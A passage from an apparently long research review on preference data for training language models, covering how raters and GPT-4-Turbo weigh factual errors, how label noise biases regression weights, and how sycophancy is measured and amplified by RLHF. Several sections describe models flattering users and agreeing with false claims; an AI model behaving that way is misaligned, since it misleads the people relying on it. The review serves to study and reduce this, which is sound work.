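The user chose A. The codes record the direction of each difference but not its size, so a comparison of one moderate error with four gets the same code as a comparison of one with two. A code of +1 for errors means fewer errors. A difference in length counts only if the shorter response has less than 70% as many words as the longer one.

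The pair also shows that one fault can affect several attributes. Response B recommends a museum, which GPT-4-Turbo recorded as a broken constraint, opposition to the user's stance and a moderate error. Such overlaps make the three weights hard to estimate separately.

Li and colleagues used the same kind of model as Sharma and colleagues, with a weaker prior (scale 0.1). They fitted the model to each scenario separately because preferences varied a lot between scenarios. For each scenario, they fitted it ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the pairs each time, and averaged the weights.

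Li and colleagues then had GPT-4-Turbo and 31 other language models choose which response in each of the same pairs better addressed the query. They presented each pair in both orders so that any bias toward the first or second position would cancel out. The regressions predicted 78.1% of the users' choices, 86.8% of GPT-4-Turbo's, and about 80% for most of the other models.

### Errors

Li and colleagues express each weight as a probability, which they call the degree of preference. It is the chance that a response wins if it does better on one attribute and equals its rival on the rest. These are their averages across scenarios, with the log-odds added:

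| Response has fewer | Users | Log-odds | GPT-4-Turbo | Log-odds | Highest of the other 31 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49.0% | −0.04 | 50.1% | 0.00 | 50.5% |
| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 0.10 | 58.0% | 0.32 | 55.7% |
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 0.53 | 76.2% | 1.16 | 65.3% |

The weight on severe errors is 2.2 times as large for GPT-4-Turbo as for users. Users choose the response with fewer severe errors at odds of 1.7 to 1, and GPT-4-Turbo chooses it at 3.2 to 1. Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors.

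This is a fair summary of the comparison with GPT-4-Turbo, but it makes the users sound more careless than they were. Avoiding severe errors is among their three most preferred attributes in 8 of the 11 scenarios, and first in four of them, including exam questions and knowledge questions. The three exceptions are advice, coding and functional writing such as emails. In the last column of the table, none of the other 31 models is far above the users, so GPT-4-Turbo is the unusual judge in this comparison.

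GPT-4-Turbo wrote the error labels, using a prompt that included a reference answer it had also generated. Its weight therefore shows how closely its choices follow its own labels, while the users' weight shows how closely they agree with GPT-4-Turbo's labels. GPT-4-Turbo may also have been better at spotting errors, since it was one of the strongest models of its time.

If GPT-4-Turbo had wrongly given the shelf life of a hard-boiled egg as two weeks, it would have marked the correct answer of one week as an error. As a judge, it would then probably have chosen the wrong answer. The regression would count this choice as sensitivity to errors, while a user who chose the one-week answer because they knew it was right would appear insensitive to them. Li and colleagues do not raise this problem, so its size in their data is unknown. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports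 evidence of it in a related setting, where models used as judges marked wrong answers as correct when they had given the same wrong answers themselves. This inflated the scores of weaker models.

A simple check would be to have a different model label the errors and see whether GPT-4-Turbo's 76.2% falls. Sharma and colleagues repeated their labelling with Claude 2 and got similar results, but they studied only human choices, so their check doesn't apply to this comparison.

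Some of the gap probably has nothing to do with errors. Li and colleagues note that GPT-4-Turbo has larger weights than people for most of the attributes it prefers. One would expect this when comparing a single judge with a crowd, because the users' votes mix many people's tastes and slips, and both shrink the pooled weights. The full dataset has only about two and a half conversations per person, too few to fit separate weights for each user.

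The prior also distorts the comparison. If an attribute differs in half of a scenario's 400 pairs, the prior lowers its weight by about 0.2, by a rough calculation, compared with about 0.05 in the much larger dataset that Sharma and colleagues used. Adding 0.2 back to both weights for severe errors lowers their ratio from 2.2 to about 1.9 but doesn't change the difference between them.

The effect is larger for minor errors because they were rare, at 0.23 per response, so few pairs can have differed in them. A modest dislike of minor errors could easily produce a figure near 50%, so the first row of the table is weak evidence of indifference.

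However, Li and colleagues removed the votes in which users declared a tie or said that both responses were bad. Some of these votes probably came from users who read a correct and an incorrect response and had no preference, so keeping them would have lowered the weight users gave to errors. GPT-4-Turbo had no option to declare a tie.

### What noisy labels do to the weights

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of GPT-4's labels may be wrong but consider this unimportant because their dataset is large. A larger dataset reduces the influence of chance on the estimated weight, but it doesn't remove any bias caused by labelling errors.

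*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates the usual bias with simulated data. Adding random error to a predictor reduced its regression slope from 0.49 to 0.29, while adding a constant error left the slope unchanged. A constant error has no effect at all when pairs of responses are compared, because if the labeller scores every response one point too high on friendliness, the extra point cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

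Random error in the labels could make people look less sensitive to mistakes than they are. If users really chose the response with fewer severe errors 76.2% of the time, as GPT-4-Turbo does, but the labels pointed to the wrong response in a quarter of the pairs, the regression would estimate 0.75 × 76.2% + 0.25 × 23.8%, or 63.1%. That is almost exactly what Li and colleagues found for users. The estimate would be the same if half of the labelled differences didn't exist and users chose at random in those pairs. The estimate for GPT-4-Turbo would not shrink in this way if the model repeated its labelling mistakes when judging.

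The labels were probably fairly accurate. Four of the paper's authors checked 50 pairs. They accepted 160 of the 188 errors that GPT-4-Turbo had listed, and in 90 of the 100 responses they found no errors that it had missed. Correcting most of the disputed errors would not have reversed which response had fewer errors. Label noise therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between users and GPT-4-Turbo.

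But the checkers could already see the labels they were reviewing, which makes it easy to agree with them and overlook missing ones. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, had 14 experts label 900 responses from scratch, which took 90 hours. GPT-4 and Claude 3 found only a small share of the errors the experts found. Kamoi and colleagues chose tasks that were hard for language models, so GPT-4-Turbo presumably did better on ordinary Arena questions, where many of the responses came from weak models and contained obvious mistakes.

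A missed severe error biases the weight when both responses contain one and the labeller catches only one of them, because the code then records a difference where there is none. Such pairs must have been fairly common, given an average of 0.59 severe errors per response. If only one response contains a severe error and the labeller misses it, the code is 0 instead of +1 or −1, so the pair provides no information about severe errors but does not bias the weight.

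Noise can push weights away from zero as well as towards it. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) calls the belief that noise always pulls weights towards zero a widespread misconception. The belief holds for a linear regression with one predictor and random errors. With several predictors or a logistic model, even random errors can push a weight away from zero, and systematic errors can push it in any direction.

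For example, suppose raters give errors a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 0, and the two attributes correlate at 0.5. If only 60% of the variance in the error labels is real, a linear regression returns weights of about 0.53 for errors and 0.24 for clarity. Clarity gets a positive weight because it carries some of the information missing from the error labels. In the same way, the weights for relevance or rich information could include part of the users' real dislike of errors.

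Systematic errors are harder to notice because they can occur in labels that look accurate. TeBlunthuis and colleagues labelled 448,000 comments from news sites with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. It was 92% accurate, but it wrongly marked comments as toxic more often when they mentioned race or ethnicity. In a regression on its labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic. The researchers could not detect this relationship when they used human labels.

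Labellers might similarly overlook errors in confidently written AI responses. The regression would then underestimate how much they dislike errors in such responses, and might attribute some of their preference for correct responses to confidence.

Errors in the choices also bias the estimated weights. In a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), random errors lowered the estimate of a true logistic weight of 1.0 to about 0.62. Two other simulated annotators made fewer errors overall but caused larger biases because their errors were systematic.

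Researchers can correct for noisy labels if they know how noisy the labels are. One method, simulation extrapolation, adds extra noise to the labels, records how the weights change as the noise increases, and extrapolates back to estimate the weights without noise. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) used this method in a study of interview answers scored by language models. After the correction, some attributes were no longer statistically significant, but the most important one remained far more important than the rest.

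Other methods combine many machine labels with a smaller set of human ones. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews several and adds that keeping the labelling model's probabilities, instead of only its most likely label, can make the estimates more precise. To use these methods, Li and colleagues would have needed far more human labels than they collected. Their check of the label for whether a response supported the user's stance covered only six responses.

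### Supporting the user's stance

Users expressed a subjective stance in only 388 of the 5,240 prompts. Li and colleagues fitted the model to these prompts alone and found that the attribute users preferred most was support for their stance. They call this preference sycophancy. GPT-4-Turbo's top three attributes were instead avoiding severe errors, clarity and rich information.

With only 388 pairs, the weight is uncertain. If the two responses differ in their support for the stance in half of the pairs, the standard error is about four percentage points, before accounting for overlap with other attributes. Attributes whose effects are only a few points apart could easily change rank in a new sample.

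The label itself is a bigger problem, because the 388 prompts mix requests with opinions and factual beliefs, and a single weight covers them all. In the Paris example, the two "stances" were a preference for vegan food and a wish to avoid museums and other lengthy activities. A response that respects these wishes is just doing what the user asked. GPT-4-Turbo had to judge whether a response supported the stance even if it was incorrect or unfair, but a preference for vegan food can't be incorrect.

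Even with better labels, a model without interactions could not identify sycophancy. An interaction lets the weight of one attribute depend on the level of another. The model needs one here because whether agreeing with a user is a fault depends on whether the user is right.

For example, one group of raters might give agreement a weight of 0.5 when the user is right and 0 when the user is wrong, while a second group gives it 0.4 either way. If users are right 80% of the time, the regression will give both groups a weight of about 0.4, even though only the second rewards sycophancy. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their model may miss interactions in general. Fitting each scenario separately lets the weights vary with the type of task, but not with whether the user is right.

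The same objection applies to the weight that Sharma and colleagues found for matching the user's beliefs. However, they also ran a separate experiment in which the user was always wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and compared responses that agreed with the user to responses that corrected the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. But the bare corrections were very short, so this figure doesn't separate the effect of agreement from the effects of length and detail. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, although for the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time.

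Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and the agreeing responses were unusually persuasive because Sharma and colleagues had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The workers were also judging somebody else's misconception, so they had no belief of their own to defend. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether people can recognise a convincing falsehood. Later studies have tested more directly whether people reward agreement with their own views.

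Sharma and colleagues also generated up to 32 responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. When there were more responses to select from, the selected response was less likely to give a wrong answer that the user had suggested or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Both are kinds of sycophancy, and both should have become more common if the reward model mainly rewarded agreement. A positive weight on agreement in the training data is thus compatible with less sycophancy after selection, perhaps because the reward model also rewards truthfulness.

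### Admitting limits

The users' dislike of responses that admit limits is more consistent across tasks. Admitting limits is among their three least preferred attributes in 9 of the 11 scenarios, compared with 2 for GPT-4-Turbo. Li and colleagues found this dislike especially clear for unsafe requests and for conversation, and infer that users want an answer to every query, including unsafe ones.

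The weight for admitting limits probably reflects, in part, whether the response attempted the task, because the list has no separate attribute for that. The label covers admitting a mistake, saying that the model can't access the internet, and any statement of the form "I cannot do something". In many of these cases, the response also fails to do what the user wanted. A user who chooses an actual itinerary over an apology for lacking current opening hours may have nothing against the apology, so the weight doesn't establish that people dislike honesty about uncertainty.

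### Changing the responses to fit the weights

Li and colleagues tested whether they could use the weights to raise or lower a model's scores. They told four models to write responses with either the three attributes a judge most preferred in that scenario or the three it least preferred. They then measured how often these responses beat reference responses from GPT-4-Turbo.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, asking GPT-4-Turbo for the three favourite attributes raised its win rate from 50% to 82%. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the same strategy raised none of the four models' win rates by more than three points, but asking for the least liked attributes lowered GPT-4-Turbo's win rate from 50% to 22%.

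Two of the paper's authors judged responses to 80 prompts. When asked for the favourite attributes, the four models won 3, 0, 1 and 0 more comparisons. When asked for the least liked ones, they won 2, 4, 16 and 12 fewer. The weights were evidently more useful for making a response worse than for making it better. This may be because the models' normal responses already had most of what people like.

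These results are some evidence that the weights reflect causes, because Li and colleagues changed the responses instead of only observing them. But each instruction changed three attributes at once, and probably others too. For example, admitting limits was often among the three least liked attributes, and a model told to admit its limits may also stop answering the question.

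## Agreement with the user's stance when the user is right or wrong

A single weight on agreement can't show whether raters reward sycophancy, because users are often right, and agreeing with them is then accurate. To separate accurate agreement from sycophancy, a researcher has to judge whether the user's claim is correct before looking at how each response treats it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) breaks the preferences in three datasets into interpretable attributes. It treats sycophancy as "inappropriate agreement", which leaves out cases where the user is right.

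### Judging the claim before the response

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, did the grading. It first picked out the claims in the user's message and gave each one of seven validity labels:

- Valid claims are accurate and well supported, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun.
- Partially valid claims lack an important qualification, such as that cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet.
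- Invalid claims are false, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space.
- Unsupported claims lack solid evidence, such as that turmeric cures arthritis.
- Contested claims divide experts, such as that remote work is more productive.
- Religious or value-based claims rest on faith or moral principles that evidence can't settle.
- Unverifiable claims concern the user's own experience, such as that her boss yelled at her today.

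The grader then sorted the response to each claim into one of seven types on an agreeability scale from 0 to 6: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation. A response can be sycophantic without saying that the user is right. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the response calls the science complex and still debated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues class this as implicit agreement because the science is settled.

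Fixed rules use the validity label and the response type to identify inappropriate agreement and inappropriate pushback, such as strongly challenging a valid claim.

To check the grader, three of the authors labelled 299 responses and discussed their disagreements. The grader matched their majority verdict on 275 responses, or 92%. In all 24 mismatches, it flagged inappropriate agreement where the majority found none, so about 15% of its 155 positive verdicts were false positives by the authors' standard. It also matched the experts' agreed verdict on 93% of another 99 responses.

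The main grader may be less accurate on the preference datasets than on the validation examples. When two other language models graded the same pairs, any two of the three graders agreed on whether a response was inappropriately agreeable for only 71% to 78% of responses. They agreed on which response in a pair was more agreeable, or that the two were tied, for 54% to 61% of pairs. This low agreement could also mean that the other two graders are poor.

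### The margins, with and without ties

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. Of these, 18,060 came from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used for their regression, and 12,759 from Chatbot Arena. The other 10,964 came from Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, in which annotators from five countries chose among four responses. Comparing the chosen response with each of the other three gives 32,891 pairs.

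Their main measure, the margin, is the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the other response, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last two columns of the table exclude ties.

| Dataset | Chosen more agreeable | Tie | Chosen less agreeable | Margin | Margin without ties | More agreeable response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +17.5 | 59% |
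| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +17.8 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +5.0 | 52% |

The margin with ties shows how much of a dataset could teach a model to agree, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues fairly call it weak. But tied pairs can't show whether raters care about agreement, because the two responses don't differ in it. Without ties, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena have nearly identical margins, so the gap between their published margins comes from how often the responses differed in agreement, not from raters' tastes. Community Alignment's margin is still well below theirs.

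The 59% figure does not control for length, detail or correctness, so agreeable responses may win partly because they are better in other ways. Grading errors probably make the figure too low. If the grader picked the wrong response as more agreeable in a quarter of the untied pairs, an observed 59% would correspond to a true 68%. The overall margins stayed positive under the two other graders, at 7 to 10 points for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 points for Community Alignment.

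### When the user is wrong

The most direct evidence on sycophancy comes from pairs in which exactly one response agreed inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report these in an appendix, along with pairs in which exactly one response pushed back inappropriately. Dividing their figures gives the share of such pairs in which raters chose the faulty response:

| Fault in one of the two responses | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
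|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate agreement | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Inappropriate pushback | 41% | 26% | 39% |

Raters in the first two datasets slightly prefer unearned agreement. The true preference may be even smaller, because the grader sometimes mistakes appropriate agreement for unearned agreement, and raters have good reason to like appropriate agreement. In Chatbot Arena, users disliked responses that wrongly contradicted them much more than they liked responses that wrongly agreed with them. Part of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable dislike of being corrected when one is right.

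The margins also vary with the validity of the claim and its subject. These figures include ties:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
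| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character | too few | too few | −7.7 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that users prefer validation mainly where agreement is often appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF well but is hard to reconcile with Chatbot Arena, where the largest margin they report is 23.4 points, for invalid moral claims. Taken at face value, this means Arena users favored agreement most when they were wrong about how to treat other people.

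The paper prints only cells with more than 100 comparisons but doesn't give their sizes, so the margin of error is uncertain. If half the comparisons were ties, it would be about 13 points either way with 100 comparisons and between 6 and 7 with 400. These margins are small enough to establish that the Arena figure is positive, but possibly not that it exceeds the figure for valid claims. The true value behind the −2.3 in Community Alignment could easily be zero.

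The second reason is that messages in Chatbot Arena contain about 2.5 claims on average, and each message apparently takes the worst validity label among its claims. A message can also count under several subjects. If a user gets a date wrong while complaining about a friend, the message could therefore end up in the "invalid moral" cell even though only the date is wrong.

The preference for agreement also varied with how open the user seemed to disagreement, which the grader rated from defensive to inviting criticism. When Arena users made valid claims, the margin in favor of the more agreeable response was 21.8 points if they seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 if they seemed open. When users who seemed open made invalid claims, the margin was −3.5, a slight preference for the less agreeable response. Since Arena's raters are its users, this may simply mean that people who ask for criticism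 value it.

### Who rates, and under what instructions

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets partly to the raters' role. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick whichever response they like. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. The researchers suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may have judged with values more explicitly in mind. They recommend recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing datasets so that the reward for agreement isn't concentrated in cases where users need correcting.

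This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the datasets differ in many other ways. For example, users talk about their own character in 37% of the Community Alignment examples but only about 10% of the Chatbot Arena examples. As the stakes (the harm that wrong agreement could do) go from low to high, the margin also rises from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but falls from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

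Resistance to false claims also varies within Community Alignment. Among its American annotators, the margin in favor of agreement was +10.1 for invalid factual claims and +3.4 for valid ones, the reverse of what one would hope. The +10.1 figure comes from only about 125 choices, so it may be due to chance. A proper test would give the same pairs of responses to similar raters under different instructions.

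### Validation in personal advice

Many requests for advice contain no factual claim to check. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, therefore study what they call social sycophancy, the excessive protection of a user's "face", or desired self-image. They had GPT-4o label three forms of it in preference data: validating the user's feelings or perspective, giving indirect suggestions instead of clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing of the problem.

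They compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,445 advice queries from three datasets (PRISM, LMSys and UltraFeedback) and did the same for 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Each label is a yes or a no, so the difference between the rates for preferred and rejected responses is the same kind of margin as in the tables above.

| Behaviour | Advice queries, preferred | Rejected | Margin | HH-RLHF, preferred | Rejected | Margin |
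|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | +5 | 5% | 4% | +1 |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | +4 | 47% | 41% | +6 |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | −1 | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The differences for validation and indirectness are statistically significant, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference datasets reward social sycophancy. However, the margins are small, and accepting the user's framing, the behaviour closest to leaving a false belief uncorrected, is not rewarded. The analysis also doesn't separate deserved validation from undeserved validation, so comforting a user who has been treated badly counts the same as comforting one who has behaved badly.

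The UltraFeedback preferences come from AI rather than humans, but they probably have little influence on the result. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), drew only 99 of its 1,404 queries from UltraFeedback and 946 from PRISM.

Experiments give stronger evidence for personal conflicts, because the researchers decide who receives agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants were randomly assigned to read a response that either took the poster's side or matched the community's verdict. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot set either to endorse their actions or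 not to.

In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, a difference of 0.64 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined disputes and 0.46 for the real ones. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The preference was modest. For the real conflicts, the published uncertainty implies that a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other chatbot roughly 59% of the time. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants, who again trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

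These ratings may reflect persuasion as well as a taste for flattery. Participants who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were in the right, by about two points out of seven for the imagined disputes and one for the real ones. Someone who now believes she did nothing wrong will naturally think well of a response that says so. In the live conversations she may be right, since no community had ruled on her conflict.

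### How training can amplify a small bias

*ELEPHANT* reports that language models validated the user in 72% of responses to everyday advice queries, compared with 22% of people's responses. Yet preferred responses in the advice datasets were only five points more validating than rejected ones. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training could turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour.

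In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the reward model's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a user states something false, and the untrained model agrees half the time. Raters prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.2. If the reward model learns this preference exactly, and gives all agreeing responses one score and all correcting responses another, agreeing responses score 0.2 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2β), so the model agrees 55% of the time when β is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 88% when it is 10.

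Training amplifies sycophancy only if, among the responses the model already gives to a user's false claim, those that agree score higher on average than those that correct the user. If corrections score higher, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. Training can't amplify agreement that the model never produces. Comparing averages is enough to predict the direction when training is gentle. When training pushes harder toward high scores, the highest-scoring responses count most, so a few very appealing falsehoods can make the model more sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average.

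Shapira and colleagues trace the condition for training to increase sycophancy back to the raters. The raters' log-odds of choosing agreement must be positive on average, counting only pairs that compare an agreeing response with a correcting one. This average can be negative even when raters favor agreement in most pairs. If they choose it 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.11, and gentle training will reduce sycophancy. The condition is exact if the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices. Otherwise, the raters' bias toward agreement must be larger than the model's error.

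To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This might also explain why the same kind of selection made responses less sycophantic on some of Sharma and colleagues' tests.

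The experiment is evidence that reward affects behaviour, but not that raters' preferences affect reward. A reward model may score a false answer highly because raters preferred it, or because the model fails to detect that it is false. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that raters may favour agreement because they share the user's misconception. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, and using separate raters would reduce it.

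Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed gradual amplification in a training experiment that used an AI judge instead of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses, and trained a small model under instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two versions grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that amplification can happen but doesn't establish how common it is.

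Models can also become sycophantic before any preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three sycophancy benchmarks to test three open models after each stage of training. The preference stage raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, but the average change across all nine was about +0.3. After the previous stage, in which models learn from example responses, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training may therefore amplify sycophancy, but it is probably not the main source in these models.

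### How far the claim survives

The evidence that people favour agreement is strongest for personal conflicts, where random assignment rules out differences between the people who received agreement and those who didn't. For other claims, two older datasets show a modest tendency to favour agreement, much of which could reflect a preference for accurate responses. Community Alignment gives little reason to think the tendency is universal.

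None of the preference datasets records whether raters knew that the user's claim was false, so some raters may have chosen a sycophantic response because they didn't know the facts rather than because they preferred agreement.

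## Experiments and reading records on errors that raters miss

The evidence so far is mixed on how much factual errors affect raters' preferences. HelpSteer2's scores for correctness and helpfulness correlate at 0.94, which could mean that correctness was nearly all that mattered to its trained raters. In the Chatbot Arena regressions, however, having fewer severe errors raised a response's chance of being chosen to only about 63%.

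The two figures may measure different things. Raters may miss an error in a response, or notice it without thinking less of the response. HelpSteer2's raters supplied the correctness scores, so those scores reflect only the errors they noticed. Suppose 100 responses contain an error and raters notice 30. Those 30 get low scores for both correctness and helpfulness, and the other 70 get high scores for both. The two scores are highly correlated even though the raters missed most of the errors. In the Arena regressions, a language model labelled the errors, so the labels included errors that users never noticed.

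A weight estimated from choices therefore mixes noticing with weighting. Take two responses that are equal apart from one error. If a share n of raters notice it and pick the correct response with probability c, while the rest choose at random, the correct response wins with probability nc + (1 − n)/2. Each row of this table gives a win rate of 63%:

| Raters who notice the error | Those who then pick the correct response | Log-odds weight among those who notice |
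|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 76% | 1.15 |
| 26% | 100% | unlimited |

In the first row, all raters see the error but care little about it, while in the last row most raters miss it and those who notice it always penalize it heavily. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which responses contain errors and how often raters notice them.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

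*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared overall quality scores with ten types of error: harmful content, poor fluency, exceeding what a chatbot can do, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresenting the prompt (labelled "inconsistency") and self-contradiction. Crowdworkers marked which errors each of 900 texts contained, and a separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models or taken from the source datasets.

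Hosking and colleagues then regressed the quality scores on the error marks using a Lasso, which penalises weights by their size, as the Laplace prior does. Six of the ten error types received a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The other four types were very rare, so their zero weights mean little. By a rough calculation, the penalty reduces the weight of an error that occurs in 1% of texts by one point, but reduces the weight of factual errors, which crowdworkers marked in 6% of texts, by only about 0.2 points. The penalty therefore probably doesn't explain why refusal's weight was so much larger.

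The low weight on factual errors doesn't show that people tolerate them. One group marked the errors and another gave the scores, and the second group wasn't told to check facts. The scorers may have missed errors such as a wrong date, which is harder to notice than a refusal.

The experiment also tested for the halo effect by showing some raters a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such a response is irrelevant but no less factually accurate, and the instructions asked raters to judge factuality regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors in these responses. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression that affects how they judge each type of error. The people who marked errors also gave an overall score, and these scores correlated more strongly with almost every error type than the other group's did. Checking for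 errors may have led raters to give them more weight in the overall score, or the same impression may have influenced both judgments.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of 1,500 responses. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 responses to estimate the true error rates. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out responses that refused the request:

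| Instruction to the model | Errors marked by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| Authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.20 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 0.24 |

The assertive responses contained about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked less than a third as many in them. Complexity made little difference. The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they may not have had time. They earned 60 pence per pair and a median of just over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically took less than three minutes to check two responses for every type of error.

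The ratios are imprecise because each row is based on only about 60 responses. For example, the researchers found 14 errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones. They also knew what they were testing. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so the instruction changed more than tone.

The ratios probably also understate what individuals notice. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues pooled four raters' marks by majority and split ties. Assuming they did the same here, we would expect a ratio of 0.21 if each rater independently noticed 30% of the errors, which is still a minority.

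### What raters read

Raters can't notice errors in text they don't read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what people read while choosing between responses. They had 300 participants compare 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three raters per pair. The text was blurred, and participants moved the mouse over it to reveal the words. In their dataset, PreferRead, a word counts as read if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

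By this measure, participants read about 55% of the words in the responses. Readers barely pause on words like "the", so some skipping is expected. But the skipped words clustered towards the end of each response, especially the rejected one, so participants often seem to have decided before they finished reading. In 54% of trials they went back to a section they had left. They returned to the response they chose in 38% of trials and to the rejected one in 25%, which looks more like confirming a choice than testing it.

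Reading less was not linked to more disagreement. Pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. De Langis and colleagues infer that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of the choices, though they warn that it may cause raters to overlook relevant information.

The data don't fully support the first inference, because nobody checked whether the responses were correct. Suppose a long, friendly answer gives the wrong shelf life for boiled eggs in its last sentence. Two raters who stop halfway will probably both choose that answer, while two who read to the end may disagree because only one knows the right figure. Agreement measures whether raters make the same choice, even if that choice is a mistake. PreferRead shows that people leave text unread where errors could be, but it doesn't show how many errors they miss as a result.

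Natural reading is similarly uneven. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams and mouse records to track how 59 crowdworkers read chatbots' answers to their questions about topics they had heard of but didn't know well. Participants paid the most attention to the early parts of the responses, and some barely read the response. Chang and colleagues note that the responses usually had no errors obvious to someone unfamiliar with the topic. More careful reading wouldn't have helped participants much in catching the errors that remained.

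### Planted errors

Researchers can be surest that a response contains an error when they insert it themselves. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a model write two responses to each of 100 factual questions. They then changed one to three facts in one response, such as names, numbers or dates, and tried to keep its style the same. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the less accurate response gives the tower nine storeys instead of eight and suggests sabotage as a possible cause of the tilt.

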